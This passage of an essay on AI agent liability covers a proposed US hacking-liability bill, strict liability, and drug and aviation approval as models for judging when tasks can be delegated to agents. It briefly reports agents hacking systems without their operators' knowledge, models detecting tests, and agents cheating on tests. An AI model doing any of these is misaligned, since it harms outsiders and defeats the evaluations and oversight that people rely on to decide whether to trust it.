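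It is harder to establish liability for hacking. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits *intentional* access without authorisation, and a company whose agent broke in without its knowledge didn't intend to do so. Senators Hawley and Murphy want to close this gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

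Under that wording, a developer's own tests become evidence. A company that had measured its model's hacking ability would find it hard to deny knowing about it. This encourages careful companies to document their safeguards, but it could also tempt others to test less thoroughly. The phrase "had reason to know" will deter them only if courts read it strictly. The bill would not help a customer whose agent merely chose the wrong tariff code.

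It was still a bill on 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals that the next Congress might take up. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Donald Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on AI, could veto it.

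The Future of Life Institute (2026) thinks negligence rules are too hard on victims, who can't prove negligence because they can't see the design and safety decisions made inside a laboratory. It proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful, as companies that use explosives do. This would make guarantees like the $3 one almost automatic, and victims wouldn't have to win access to a company's records first. But a developer would also pay when a customer used a good agent foolishly, unless the law divided the blame, and would pass the expense on to customers who used it well. Strict liability is easiest to defend where the victim never chose to use the agent, as with Hugging Face.

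Lawsuits may also make evidence public. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and a non-profit has sued the company under California's computer crime law. The complaints prove little, but in either case a court could order OpenAI to hand over test results that no customer could demand.

### How medicine and aviation earn approval

Regulators of drugs and aircraft faced these problems long before AI, and they solved them differently.

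Drug regulators rely mostly on outcomes. A company tests a drug on people with a particular illness, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment, and the regulator approves it for that illness. The last stage of trials before approval often involves a few hundred to 3,000 patients. By the rule of three, a drug that caused no liver failure in 3,000 patients could still cause it in one patient in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug is on sale.

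Designers of airliners have to show that a catastrophic failure is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take three billion hours without a crash, or more than 340 years of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, work out how each could fail, and duplicate the critical ones, as in the freight company's safety case. They can do this because they understand the parts. If Nadella is right that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its causes, a developer can apply this method to the controls around a model but not to the model itself.

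Medicine is the closer comparison for the model itself, because doctors have long used drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. Those drugs needed good trials for a stated use, and an AI agent could be approved for customs declarations in the same way without being approved for payroll. But unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval, and it may detect that it is being tested. America's drug regulator has dealt with part of the first problem for AI medical devices by letting makers describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. It has no equivalent answer for models that detect tests.

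Another aviation practice worth copying is its protection for people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can do so confidentially through a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. Legislators who want both heavy liability for AI companies and full incident reports will need a similar arrangement, because a company that expects every report to become evidence against it will file as few as it can.

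### What each kind of task needs

Legislators sometimes decide that no available evidence is enough. On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, which stops California's employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. For most other tasks, users decide how much evidence is enough. The trial numbers below come from applying the rule of three to invented but plausible stakes.

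| Task | Stakes and reversibility | Evidence that would justify delegation | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email or report that a person will read | Low; easy to reverse | The reader's own check | Yes |
| Rescheduling lessons or sorting receipts | Low; usually reversible | About 300 clean cases, if a mistake costs 100 times what an action saves | Users can collect it themselves |
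| Writing code in a closed test environment | Moderate; reversible while it stays there | Success rates on similar work, plus tests the agent can't alter | Largely, though agents sometimes cheat on tests |
| Researching a legal or medical question | High; reversible until somebody acts on the answer | Error rates for that task, including omissions | Only in part, and the results are hard to compare |
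| Paying approved suppliers under a fixed limit | Moderate; hard to reverse | Tested limits, attack tests and thousands of clean payments | The user can test the limits; few suppliers publish failure rates |
| Filing customs declarations | High; expensive to reverse | About 12,000 clean trials, or a safety case with independent checks | Not unless companies pool their records |
| Handling confidential data with access to email | High; irreversible | Controls that block disclosure, tested by skilled attackers | In part; nobody knows how often new attacks would succeed |
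| Dismissing an employee | High; hard to reverse | Error rates for different groups of workers, and reasons a person can check | Rarely; California requires more than an automated system |
| Acting freely on the internet with strong hacking skills | Possibly catastrophic, including for outsiders; irreversible | A safety case that outsiders have checked, with tests the model can't recognise | No |
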